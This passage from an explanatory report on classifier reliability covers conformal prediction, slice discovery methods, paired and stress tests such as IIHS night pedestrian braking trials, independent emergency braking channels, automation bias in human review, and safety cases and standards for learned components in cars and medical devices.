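Conformal prediction, which Stutz and colleagues applied to skin conditions, works with any trained classifier. It produces sets of labels and guarantees how often they contain the right one.

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled calibration images that the network did not train on and wants the sets to contain the right label 90% of the time. For each image, the developer subtracts the softmax value of the correct label from one, so the result is high when the network gave that label a low value. The developer then sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. For a new image, the set includes every label for which one minus the softmax value is at or below the cutoff.

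If the cutoff is 0.90, the set includes every label with a softmax value of at least 0.10. The dark shape from the first section has values of 0.844 for "shadow", 0.114 for "plastic bag" and 0.042 for "pedestrian", so its set is "shadow or plastic bag". For 99% coverage, the cutoff is the largest of the 99 numbers. If that number is 0.97, the set also includes "pedestrian". A system could act when all the labels in the set allow the same action, and treat the input as doubtful otherwise.

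If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, in which case the set contains the right label. This guarantee holds even if the softmax values are inaccurate, although a poor network produces larger sets.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and over all inputs. With only 99 calibration images, the true coverage of a particular system typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Coverage can also be lower for a particular group of inputs than it is overall. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs with 200 people pushing bicycles, a system with 99% coverage could miss the right label 100 times. If all 100 misses were among those people, its sets would omit the right label for half of them.

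A developer can calibrate a known group separately, but 99% coverage then requires at least 99 calibration images from that group, and the system must be able to recognise the group while running. Setting a separate cutoff for each class removes the need to recognise the group. The system then decides whether to include "pedestrian" in a set using a cutoff fitted only to images of pedestrians, which guarantees 99% coverage for pedestrians as a whole. But people pushing bicycles are a small part of that class, so the sets could omit "pedestrian" for many of them without violating the guarantee.

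The rank argument also fails when conditions change. If the calibration images show only daylight, a night image is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking, and the real coverage may be far below the stated figure.

### Differences that no longer exist

All of these methods depend on the network's features preserving the difference between the classes it might confuse. In the earlier example, 980 bicycles and 20 people have identical features, so they also have the same distances to every training example and the same conformal set. A detector that uses only those features must accept all 1,000 inputs or reject all of them. A conformal method with a 98% coverage target could return "bicycle" alone every time and still meet that target.

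Different inputs rarely produce identical features in practice, so whether a detector can catch an error depends on how much of the difference remains. Yang and colleagues found separate clusters for aeroplanes and dogs even when both had the same label, and a detector that uses the features directly could pick up such differences. The new subtypes that Su and colleagues studied are harder to detect. Their images lay slightly closer to the average features of a training class than familiar images did, so a detector based on that distance would have been slightly less likely to flag them.

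An ensemble can catch some confident errors that a single network would miss, because each network computes its own features, and one may keep a difference between inputs that another has lost. But networks trained on the same images and labels tend to lose the same differences. When they all make the same confident mistake, their agreement makes the wrong label look more reliable.

The limit also applies to systems with few measurements. A better score computed from gaze direction would not have helped Ford's monitoring software in Philadelphia, because what appeared to be the driver's phone was in her line of sight to the road. The software needed another measurement, such as whether the camera image showed a phone in her hand.

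## How can confident errors be found before deployment?

Before deployment, developers can determine the correct answer for each test case and count the confident errors. It is harder to collect enough cases that could reveal a dangerous confusion, because they may make up only a small share of ordinary traffic or patients.

### A working procedure

The search for confident errors starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic list of the ways a system could cause harm. For a classifier, each entry describes what is present, the wrong label it might get and what the system would then do.

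| What is there | Wrong label | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Person pushing a bicycle | Bicycle | The car expects her to travel along a lane |
| Stopped car | Overhead sign | The car does not brake |
| Plastic bag | Pedestrian | The car brakes hard for nothing |

The developers then work through these steps:

1. Collect cases for each dangerous confusion, and ask several people to label each case independently.
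2. Run the classifier and count the wrong labels above the action threshold.
3. Repeat the count for each slice, such as people pushing bicycles at night.
4. Inspect the errors and look for what they have in common.
5. Repair the training data, the list of classes or the features.
6. Retest on fresh cases.

Annotators should not see the classifier's label, since it may sway them. Developers should keep every annotator's answer, not just the majority label. If five of ten annotators see a pedestrian and five see a shadow, a classifier that reports either one with 99% confidence has failed the test.

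Overall accuracy is a poor guide in step 2. *Certainty-Validity* (Anderson, 2026) sorts predictions by whether they are right and whether the system is certain. Most of the paper concerns an unusual type of network, but the sorting works for any classifier. Here are two invented classifiers with 1,000 predictions each.

| Prediction | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, above the threshold | 900 | 930 |
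| Right, below the threshold | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong, below the threshold | 45 | 10 |
| Wrong, above the threshold | 5 | 40 |

Classifiers A and B are both 95% accurate, but B makes eight times as many confident errors. A's disadvantage is that it refers 95 cases to a person, while B refers only 30.

The right repair depends on the cause. More pictures of people pushing bicycles help if the training data contained too few, and a new class helps if no existing label fits them. To check whether the network's features distinguish the confused groups, developers can freeze the earlier layers and train a new last layer to separate the groups. If this works on new images, the features already contain the needed information, and better labels may be enough. If it fails, developers probably need to retrain the earlier layers or add a sensor.

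The retest needs fresh cases because a repair may fix only the examples the developers studied. It should also cover slices that passed before, since a repair can make the classifier worse on them. *CASPER* (2026) addresses which slices to retest first after a change to a system built on language models.

### Finding slices that nobody listed

A hazard analysis covers only the confusions that someone thought of. Slice discovery looks for others by searching the test results for groups of inputs with high error rates. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an error slice as a set of inputs from one true class that share some attribute and on which the classifier does much worse than on the rest of that class. The error rate for people pushing bicycles should then be compared with the rate for other pedestrians, not with the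 rate for another class such as lorries.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is an older method that follows the usual steps. It uses a separate network to represent images and phrases as features in the same space. A clustering program then groups test images by their features, true labels and predictions, so that similar errors tend to end up in the same group. Finally, Domino uses the phrase features to describe each group in words. Because the features come from another network, Domino can in principle separate inputs that the classifier itself represents in the same way.

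The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of data and classifier, each with at least one slice where the classifier was known to perform poorly. Some slices were rare in training, some lacked a feature that usually accompanied the class, and others had many wrong training labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found no more than 23%. Because Domino missed almost two thirds of the known slices, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a classifier is safe.

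Newer methods also try to explain the errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) changes the concepts a network predicts and measures which of them drive the errors, but it works only on networks that first predict concepts people can name and then choose a label from those concepts. Street scenes are also difficult because one image contains many objects, and missing one pedestrian among thirty correctly labelled cars barely changes the image's average error. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that earlier methods for object detection still calculate errors per image, which limits what they can find out about individual objects.

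### FALCON-Discover

Domino looks for errors at any level of confidence. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *FALCON-Discover*, look only for wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.90. Their method leaves the trained classifier unchanged and calculates three kinds of signal for each prediction:

- **Certainty:** the confidence and two other measures calculated from the same probability.
- **Local support:** how close the input is to the training data, and how far its nearest neighbours there agree on a label.
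- **Stability:** how much the output changes when the program mixes the input with a nearby training example, in proportions of 10%, 20% and 30%.

For example, mixing 10% of a 50-year-old's record into a 40-year-old's gives an age of 41 and shifts the other entries in the same way. If changes this small move the probability a lot or flip the label, the prediction is unstable.

A simple weighted formula combines the signals into one score. The researchers fit the weights on validation examples with known answers, so that confident errors get high scores. They also tried a version that uses only stability. Reviewers would inspect the 20% of predictions with the highest scores. By comparison, inspecting a random 20% would find 20% of the confident errors on average.

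The tests used seven public tabular datasets, each with two classes, such as census records (Adult) and emails (Spambase). The table gives the share of confident errors in the inspected 20%, averaged over four runs.

| Data | Best earlier method | FALCON-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10.8% | 72.8% |
| Bank Marketing | 21.2% | 74.0% |
| MiniBooNE | 31.4% | 66.9% |
| Magic Telescope | 7.5% | 22.1% |
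| Nomao | 65.4% | 72.8% |
| Spambase | 46.8% | 43.7% |
| Phoneme | 51.1% | 33.3% |

On the Adult dataset, the method found an average of 84 of 117 confident errors, while the best earlier method found about 11. Its result on Magic Telescope could be due to chance, and Phoneme had too few confident errors for a reliable comparison.

The results support the method's usefulness more strongly than the explanation behind it. Cenacchi and colleagues expected weak support or instability to reveal confident errors. But on the three collections with the largest gains, a version using only the certainty signals found 79.7% of the errors, while the full method found 72.3%.

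With two classes, all the certainty signals depend only on the confidence, so that version can only learn which confidence levels to inspect. The best place to look is probably just above 0.90, because errors below that level do not count and errors usually become rarer as confidence rises. Ranking by plain confidence starts with the most confident predictions, and found only 2.5% of the errors on Adult. Much of the gain may come from searching the right confidence band, and a simple rule that inspects this band first might do nearly as well.

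The groups that the method found support the same conclusion. In Adult, one group contained 73.6% of the confident errors. Its inputs had an average support of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and mixing changed their probabilities by only 0.008 on average. These errors looked typical and stable, like the new subtypes that Su and colleagues studied. About 97% of the group's predictions were correct, so a reviewer would look at roughly 30 correct predictions for each error.

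Stability helped elsewhere and was the best signal on Nomao and Spambase. None of the tests used images, though. Cenacchi and colleagues say vision systems would need their own definitions of support and stability, because a blend of two photographs is not a realistic photograph.

### Paired cases and stress tests

A more direct way to test for merged features is to build pairs of inputs that differ only in what matters for safety. For a car, one image could show a person riding a bicycle and the other the same person pushing it on the same street. The classifier passes only if it labels both correctly. A classifier that gives both images the same label would score 50% on single images but 0% on pairs.

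In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) made 1,510 such pairs to test models that judge whether a picture breaks a written safety policy. They started with unsafe pictures and used an image-editing program to remove the feature that made each one unsafe, such as a weapon. An automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and people rejected 23% of the rest, leaving about one in five usable. Anyone who builds pairs this way therefore has to check them.

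Eight models with no special training for the task averaged 69.0% accuracy on an ordinary collection and 65.7% on the pairs. The share of unsafe pictures they caught fell from 52% to 44%. The unsafe picture in each pair was an unedited original, and the models judged each picture separately, so the edits do not explain most of the drop in accuracy. The procedure had selected pictures in which the danger was a small, removable detail, and these seem to be harder to judge.

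The most common mistake was to call both pictures safe. For one model, LLaVA 1.5, the researchers also compared the image features within each pair and found that pairs with more similar features were more likely to produce errors. This is only a correlation, but merged features would cause it. Developers can make the same comparison for a car's classifier.

The method also works with text. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) pairs one photograph with two questions that differ in a single word, such as whether to stand "behind" or "beyond" a railing at the edge of a drop.

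Stress tests change the conditions instead of the object. Synthetic tests add noise, blur or darkness to existing images, which takes little effort and usually leaves the correct label unchanged. Natural tests use new recordings made at night, in rain or with another hospital's scanner. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* suggests testing on images with severe metal artefacts, which are distortions caused by implants, and on images of anatomy unlike that in the training data.

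Tests on synthetically damaged images can make confident errors seem less likely than they are. In experiments by Su and colleagues, classifiers' confidence fell less on clear images of new subtypes than on damaged images. A classifier that becomes suitably unsure about a blurred pedestrian may therefore remain certain about a sharp picture of an unfamiliar type of pedestrian.

### Testing cars with reflective clothing

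The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, ran a physical version of the paired test. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards an adult dummy that crossed the road in the dark. They varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting but kept the car's speed and the two crossing routes the same.

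The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The strips help human drivers recognise a person's movement. The four outfits, two crossing directions and three levels of street lighting made 24 conditions with low-beam headlights. Two more conditions used high beams and black clothing. The researchers ran each condition up to three times per car and stopped early if a car clearly failed or succeeded.

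The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 trials. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its trials and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, but the Subaru Forester hit it in only 2%. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows how much the CR-V and CX-5 slowed with low beams. A 100% reduction would mean the car stopped in time.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
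|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

At 20 lux, the level that US guidance recommends for crosswalks, the Mazda slowed by 84% when the dummy wore plain black. When strips were added to the same clothes, the Mazda did not slow down at all. The Forester stopped in time in every trial except one, in which the dummy wore the strips, so such systems do not inherently fail this way.

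The CR-V had earlier earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's night test, in which the dummies always wore black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey suspect that standard dummies encourage manufacturers to design for a narrow range of appearances. Testing by slice would include dummies in other clothes.

The researchers measured braking but not the systems' labels or confidence. They suggest that the systems may have detected the strips as separate pieces instead of a human shape, but they could not check this. The failure could be a confident error only if the software gave the dummy a wrong label, but the software may instead have had too little confidence to brake or missed the dummy altogether.

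The strips were also on black clothing, while road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) tested four newer cars with a dummy in fluorescent workwear of the highest US visibility class. The clothing did no harm by day. At night, some cars were better at avoiding the dummy when it wore the workwear, while others no longer detected it at all. With the dummy in its standard clothing, the cars avoided it in 60% of night trials, up from none in AAA's 2019 tests.

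### How many clean tests are enough?

The Forester's 53 trials amount to about two per condition. A car that fails half the time in some condition still has a one in four chance of passing both trials, so passing both is weak evidence that it is reliable in that condition.

In general, if the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Therefore:

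**upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n***

A thousand test cases with no confident errors support a claim of at most 3 such errors per 1,000 cases. To support a claim of at most one in 100,000, developers need about 300,000 error-free cases. If testing turns up one confident error, they need about 474,000 cases in total.

The claim may also be about one subset of cases, such as people pushing bicycles. If they make up 2% of the cases a test fleet encounters, finding 300,000 of them by random collection would take 300,000 ÷ 0.02 = 15 million cases.

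Successive video frames are not independent. If a camera records 150 images of each person it passes, 300,000 images cover only 2,000 people. Counting each person as one case raises the upper limit on the error rate from one in 100,000 to about one in 670, or 0.15%.

Targeted sampling avoids most of the random collection. Developers can pay people to push bicycles across a test track, or search old recordings for such scenes. They need 300,000 cases instead of 15 million if the chosen cases resemble those on the road. Ten volunteers on a dry track do not represent every posture, load and kind of weather. A search that relies on the classifier's own labels would miss the people the classifier mislabels, so the search should use another sensor or human reviewers. Developers still need some random collection to find slices that nobody thought to target.

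Simulated cases are cheaper still, and simulation lets developers repeat a dangerous scene with small changes. But 300,000 clean simulated cases support the limit of one in 100,000 only for the simulated world. If the simulator does not reproduce how reflective strips shine in headlights, it cannot reveal the failure that IIHS found. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash used perfect sensors, so they could not test whether the braking system would recognise the woman. Developers can check a simulator by recreating real track tests in it and comparing the classifier's labels, confidence and features.

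### Running the classifier without control

In shadow operation, the classifier processes live inputs but its output has no effect. A car's software can label the road while a person drives, and a hospital's software can read X-rays without showing doctors the result.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes such a trial in Britain's National Health Service. Radiologists and other clinicians could not see the software's output. The team reviewed it afterwards and used the findings to choose settings and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

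A shadow trial tests the classifier with the real mix of patients, equipment and working conditions, which an old image collection may not match. *TRIAGE* warns that tests on stored data can substantially overestimate reliability in use, and recommends such trials to detect changes in calibration and inputs.

Someone still has to establish the right answers, for example from later scans or camera images. If staff check only the cases in which the software and the doctor disagree, they will miss every error that both make. Cases of rare conditions also accumulate slowly. Suppose a hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year and 250 of them show an untreated collapsed lung. If the software made no confident errors on those 250, the hospital could conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 1.2%.

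A 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found large differences in how researchers describe and report silent trials, and found no formal guidance for these trials in healthcare. A claim that software passed a silent trial is hard to judge without knowing how many cases it included and where the correct answers came from.

A shadow trial cannot show how people would respond to the output, because nobody acts on it. At Kenwood High School, a shadow trial could have measured how often the gun detector raised false alarms, but it would not have revealed that a principal might pass on an alert that safety staff had already cancelled.

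## How can the rest of the system contain a wrong label?

A car can mislabel a person and still avoid her if its planning software does not rely on the label being right. Designers can achieve this with five measures, each aimed at a different failure.

| Failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| A new label erases the object's past movement | Keep its track when the label changes |
| The system ignores objects it cannot name | Treat "unknown" as a possible hazard |
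| The top label hides a small chance of a person | Plan with the probabilities of all labels |
| The classifier abstains and nothing follows | Define a safe fallback |
| The learned software misses the object entirely | Add a simple, independent emergency channel |

### Tracks and unknown objects

Suppose a car measures an object at 6.0, 5.3 and 4.6 metres to the left of its lane, half a second apart. The object is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and, at that speed, will enter the lane in about 3.3 seconds. The car can calculate this without knowing what the object is. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. A safer design lets a new label change the guess about the object's destination but keeps its measured positions. The tracker must still check that the positions belong to one object, since joining two objects into one track would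 produce a false speed.

Predictions that use only an object's current speed and direction can be more accurate than learned ones. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared this simple method with two learned predictors on nuPlan, a benchmark for driving software. Over eight seconds, the simple method's average error was 3.9 metres, while the learned predictors' errors were 4.7 and 5.7 metres, even counting only the best of five guesses. Over three seconds, the learned predictors were better, with errors of 0.33 and 0.38 metres against 0.57. Much of nuPlan's traffic moves at a nearly constant speed, which favours the simple method.

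A planner needs a category between "safe" and "unsafe" for unknown objects. The robot in *DeepSemanticHPPC* (2020) labels a patch of ground safe or unsafe only when the probability is high and the uncertainty is low. It labels everything else "unclear" and looks at that ground from new positions before it commits to a path. A car can't look around as freely, but it can slow down and collect more images.

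### Planning with more than one label

Taş and Stiller (2020), in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, observe that planners that treat all detected objects alike become overcautious, because some of those objects do not exist. Their planner weighs alternative manoeuvres by the probability that an object is real. It reacts mildly to a doubtful object but keeps enough room to avoid a collision if the object turns out to be there.

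The dark shape from the first section shows why the rest of the system can contain a wrong label. Suppose the shape, which has a 4.2% chance of being a pedestrian, is 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph). With a half-second delay and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 24 metres to stop. That leaves 36 metres, or 2.4 seconds, to examine the shape before the car must brake hard. Slowing gently at once gives it more time. A planner that receives only the label "shadow" gets no information that would lead it to examine the shape further or slow down.

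Shah and colleagues tested whether passing class probabilities onward improves driving. They compared two predictors, Trajectron++ and HAICU, which are built on the same network, but only HAICU receives the probability of each class. Each predictor fed the same planner, which keeps the car out of the area that has a chosen probability of containing another road user. On data that included class probabilities, HAICU's three-second prediction error was 0.63 metres, compared with 0.72 metres for Trajectron++.

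In simulated driving with an eight-second horizon, the planner scored 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++ on nuPlan's overall scale, where higher is better. But nuPlan contains no class probabilities, so HAICU could not use its extra input. Its advantage probably came from more realistic uncertainty estimates, and the experiment is only indirect evidence for planning with several labels. The simple constant-speed method scored 0.72, close enough to HAICU that chance could explain the difference.

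### What should happen when the classifier abstains?

Abstention protects people only if the system then does something safe. A driverless car might slow down, stop at the roadside or rely on another sensor. A full stop is a reasonable fallback on a quiet street but can cause a crash on a motorway.

How a system can contain a wrong label also depends on who else is in control. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system for pedestrians, and tested it in a simulator. Its radar first finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then determines whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and a "safety cage" checks whether the image resembles the training data. If the image is unfamiliar, SMIRK is designed to reject it and not brake.

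This default helps prevent SMIRK from braking for a traffic cone, but SMIRK could also ignore a pedestrian who looks unusual. Borg and colleagues can defend the choice because SMIRK assists a human driver, who can still brake. A driverless car with the same rule would treat unknown objects as harmless, which was Uber's mistake.

### A simple channel with the power to brake

An emergency safety layer can detect an obstacle without identifying it. *Perception Simplex* (2022) adds such a layer to a car, separate from the ordinary driving software. The layer uses a conventional lidar program, with no neural network, to check whether something solid is ahead. If the driving software has missed an obstacle and a collision threatens, the safety layer abandons the trip and stops the car.

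Engineers can prove in advance when this lidar program will work. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* when

*y* ≥ *k* × *x* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of 0.01 for *k* and 0.2 metres for *b*, the program always detects an obstacle 0.6 metres tall once it is within 40 metres. With the same braking and delay as before, a car can stop in that distance from about 46 mph. The proof therefore also sets a speed limit.

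The guarantee holds only if the sensors work and the obstacle is standing still or moving away, as *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states. Crossing traffic remains an open problem, so the proof would not have covered the woman in Tempe. The older design also brakes for harmless obstacles in neighbouring lanes, because it has no information about where the lanes are.

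Bansal and colleagues reduce this needless braking by letting the safety layer use the neural network's estimate of the lane markings. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away. They prove that the original guarantee still holds if the borrowed information does not feed into the obstacle detector that the safety layer checks. If the safety layer borrowed from an earlier step that also feeds the detector, one fault could disable both.

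The new safety layer is riskier than the older one when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Suppose a lane fault causes a dangerous action 10% of the time and corrupts the new safety layer 20% of the time, while an unchecked obstacle fault causes a dangerous action 50% of the time. The chance of a dangerous action is then 10% with the older safety layer, 19% with the new one and 55% with neither.

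How often both fail therefore matters. In the simulated car, a single network produces the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output uses the other, as the proof requires, but bad light or an unusual scene could still make both wrong at once.

### Why designers hold back the brakes

False alarms are the main argument against a sensitive emergency channel. Real emergencies are rare, so most of the channel's alarms would be false, as with the gun detector. A needless hard stop can also cause a rear-end crash. Uber delayed emergency braking for this reason, and the NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a reaction may be reasonable in a system under development. It objected because Uber had also removed other protections.

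Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as a more severe hazard than needless braking, but one that the driver has a good chance of correcting. Needless braking can still kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

A graded response eases the conflict because mild reactions do less harm when they are wrong. Suppose the decision rule from the first section assigns a harm of 1,000 to a missed pedestrian, 10 to a needless emergency stop and 0.5 to a needless gentle slowdown. If either response would prevent the collision, an emergency stop is justified when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds about 1%, and a gentle slowdown is justified when it exceeds 0.05%. Gentle braking works only if it starts early, which is another reason to pass small probabilities to the planner.

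Uber removed its delay in stages after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. That is encouraging, but the company was testing at the time on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so the result is weak evidence about faster roads.

### How much does a second channel help?

Suppose two detection channels each miss one hazard in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects it. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same hazard once in a million cases:

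0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as glare, that defeats both. The joint rate is then approximately

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

The joint error rate is about one in 20,000, fifty times worse than if the channels erred independently. Almost all of these joint errors come from the shared cause, so adding a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help. Cutting the portion of each channel's errors that comes from the shared cause from 5% to 0.1% would lower the joint rate to about one in 500,000, even if neither channel became more accurate.

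Even ordinary programs can't be assumed to fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program separately, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Similarly, *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that neural networks with quite different designs made errors on many of the same images. The errors of networks and people overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict.

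Cars from different manufacturers can also share a weakness. In IIHS's night tests, both the Honda and the Mazda did poorly with reflective strips. The Subaru did far better, which suggests that a second system can help if it fails on different inputs.

Developers can measure the overlap by running both channels on the same cases, but not by testing each channel separately. If each channel misses 100 of 100,000 hazards and five of those misses coincide, they share roughly 5% of their misses. If the channels failed independently, the expected number of joint misses would be 0.1, or about one in every ten such tests.

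If the car brakes when either channel raises an alarm, it also brakes for more false alarms. When each channel gives one false alarm in 1,000 safe cases, the combined rate is nearly two in 1,000. Requiring both channels to agree makes false alarms rare, but then the car misses a hazard whenever either channel does. Sensors are not separate channels if the software merges their data before choosing a label, as Uber's did.

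The Volvo's own braking system could have been a more independent channel. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency so the two systems could run together, and engineers set rules for which one takes priority when both command the brakes. This backup also has limits. In European tests of a Volvo saloon with the same generation of technology, automatic braking prevented collisions with a crossing adult at car speeds up to 37 mph, while the Uber car was travelling at 44 mph when it first detected the woman.

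### When does a human reviewer help?

A reviewer who sees the program's answer first often adopts it, which is called automation bias. This weakens what could be an excellent second channel, since people and networks tend to fail on different images. A related problem, automation complacency, is the loss of attention when people watch a system that rarely fails. The NTSB reviewed the research and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation and detect failures less well when failures are rare. Reducing the classifier's errors can therefore make a human reviewer less likely to catch those that remain.

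In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI program. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
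| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right and wrong suggestions accompanied different mammograms, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Expertise reduced the bias, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong assessment in more than half of the cases with a misleading suggestion.

Time pressure makes it even harder for operators to judge independently. The Patriot crew had one minute to decide about the Tornado. According to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, a US Army assessment later found that poorly trained operators and extensive automation can produce a "de-facto fully automated system". The article also says the Tornado was flying with a second aircraft whose identification equipment worked. If the crew had known this, they would have been more likely to override the label.

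Human review is therefore most useful when the reviewer has enough time and has information the classifier lacks. A radiologist, for example, might have access to the patient's history and record an opinion before seeing the program's label. Occasional test cases with known errors can keep reviewers alert and show how many mistakes they catch. The reviewer's decision must also control what happens next, which it did not at Kenwood High School.

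### What a safety case contains

A safety case combines these measures in one argument, with evidence for each claim. SMIRK's safety case is one of the few complete published examples for a learned classifier. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. AMLAS calls for 34 documents or other pieces of evidence.

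1. Define the component's role and the hazards it could cause.
2. Turn the system's safety goal into requirements for the component.
3. Collect separate data for development, internal testing and final verification, and check their quality.
4. Train the network and test it against the requirements.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Install it in the full system and test that system in its intended conditions.

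SMIRK's overall goal is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers turned this into numerical limits, including these:

| Measure | Limit | Distance to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians | 93% | Up to 80 m |
| Missed pedestrians | At most 7% | Up to 50 m |
| False detections per image | At most 0.1% | Up to 80 m |
| Five-image sequences with no more than one miss | At least 99% | Up to 80 m |
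| Error in the pedestrian's position | At most 50 cm | Up to 80 m |

SMIRK processes ten images per second, so a false detection rate of 0.1% could mean one every 100 seconds. That is tolerable only because a false detection by the camera has no effect unless the radar has also found something on a collision course. If misses in successive images were independent, a 7% miss rate would produce two or more misses in about 4% of sequences, four times what the stricter limit for sequences allows. To meet that limit, the network would need a miss rate of about 3.3%. But successive images look alike, so real misses probably come in runs, and the length of those runs can't be predicted from an average rate.

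None of these limits is specific to confident errors. A pedestrian the network barely fails to recognise counts the same as one it confidently overlooks. Developers who use such a case as a template could add a limit on confident misses for each important slice.

The safety case also covers a very narrow set of conditions. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. The pedestrians come from the simulator's catalogue of adults in casual or business clothes, boys in jeans and male road workers. Bicycles are outside the permitted conditions, so the argument does not cover a person pushing one. Borg and colleagues warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle and note that simulated data are especially weak as examples of things that are not pedestrians.

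### What standards and laws require

Traditional car safety standards deal mainly with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. But a classifier can mislabel a pedestrian while every part works as designed. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers such hazards. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI in vehicles, and UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidance for medical devices, and the EU AI Act covers many industries.

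| Document | What it expects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, fix or accept each known risk, and search for unknown ones | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for AI components, manage their data, argue that they are safe and monitor them in use | Published in 2024 as a specification, a step below a full standard |
| UL 4600 | Build a safety case for the whole product, have it assessed independently and update it from experience | Third edition published in 2023 |
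| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Report performance for relevant patient groups, test how people use the output and plan for monitoring | Draft issued in January 2025; not binding |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Manage risks, use suitable data, declare accuracy, be robust to errors and allow effective human oversight | Duties start in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

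None of these documents sets a maximum rate of confident errors, so developers have to choose and justify their own limit. This is sensible because the harm from an error varies so much, but a weak limit can pass if nobody challenges it.

The AI Act comes closest to naming the problems in this section. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias, and it mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. But it excludes military systems, and most of its high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

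### Does a safety case make anyone safer?

Critics argue that safety cases reward paperwork. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers and become a box-ticking exercise. The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A developer could do the same with a classifier by collecting 34 documents that all support a conclusion reached in advance.

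Reports are also of little use if nobody checks them. At the time of the Tempe crash, US regulators invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require or approve them. Arizona asked companies testing cars with nobody inside for a written statement of compliance, but its transport department had no process for verifying it. NTSB (2019) recommended that federal regulators make the assessments mandatory and evaluate them continually. It also asked Arizona to have experts review each company's plan for dealing with inattentive operators before granting a permit.

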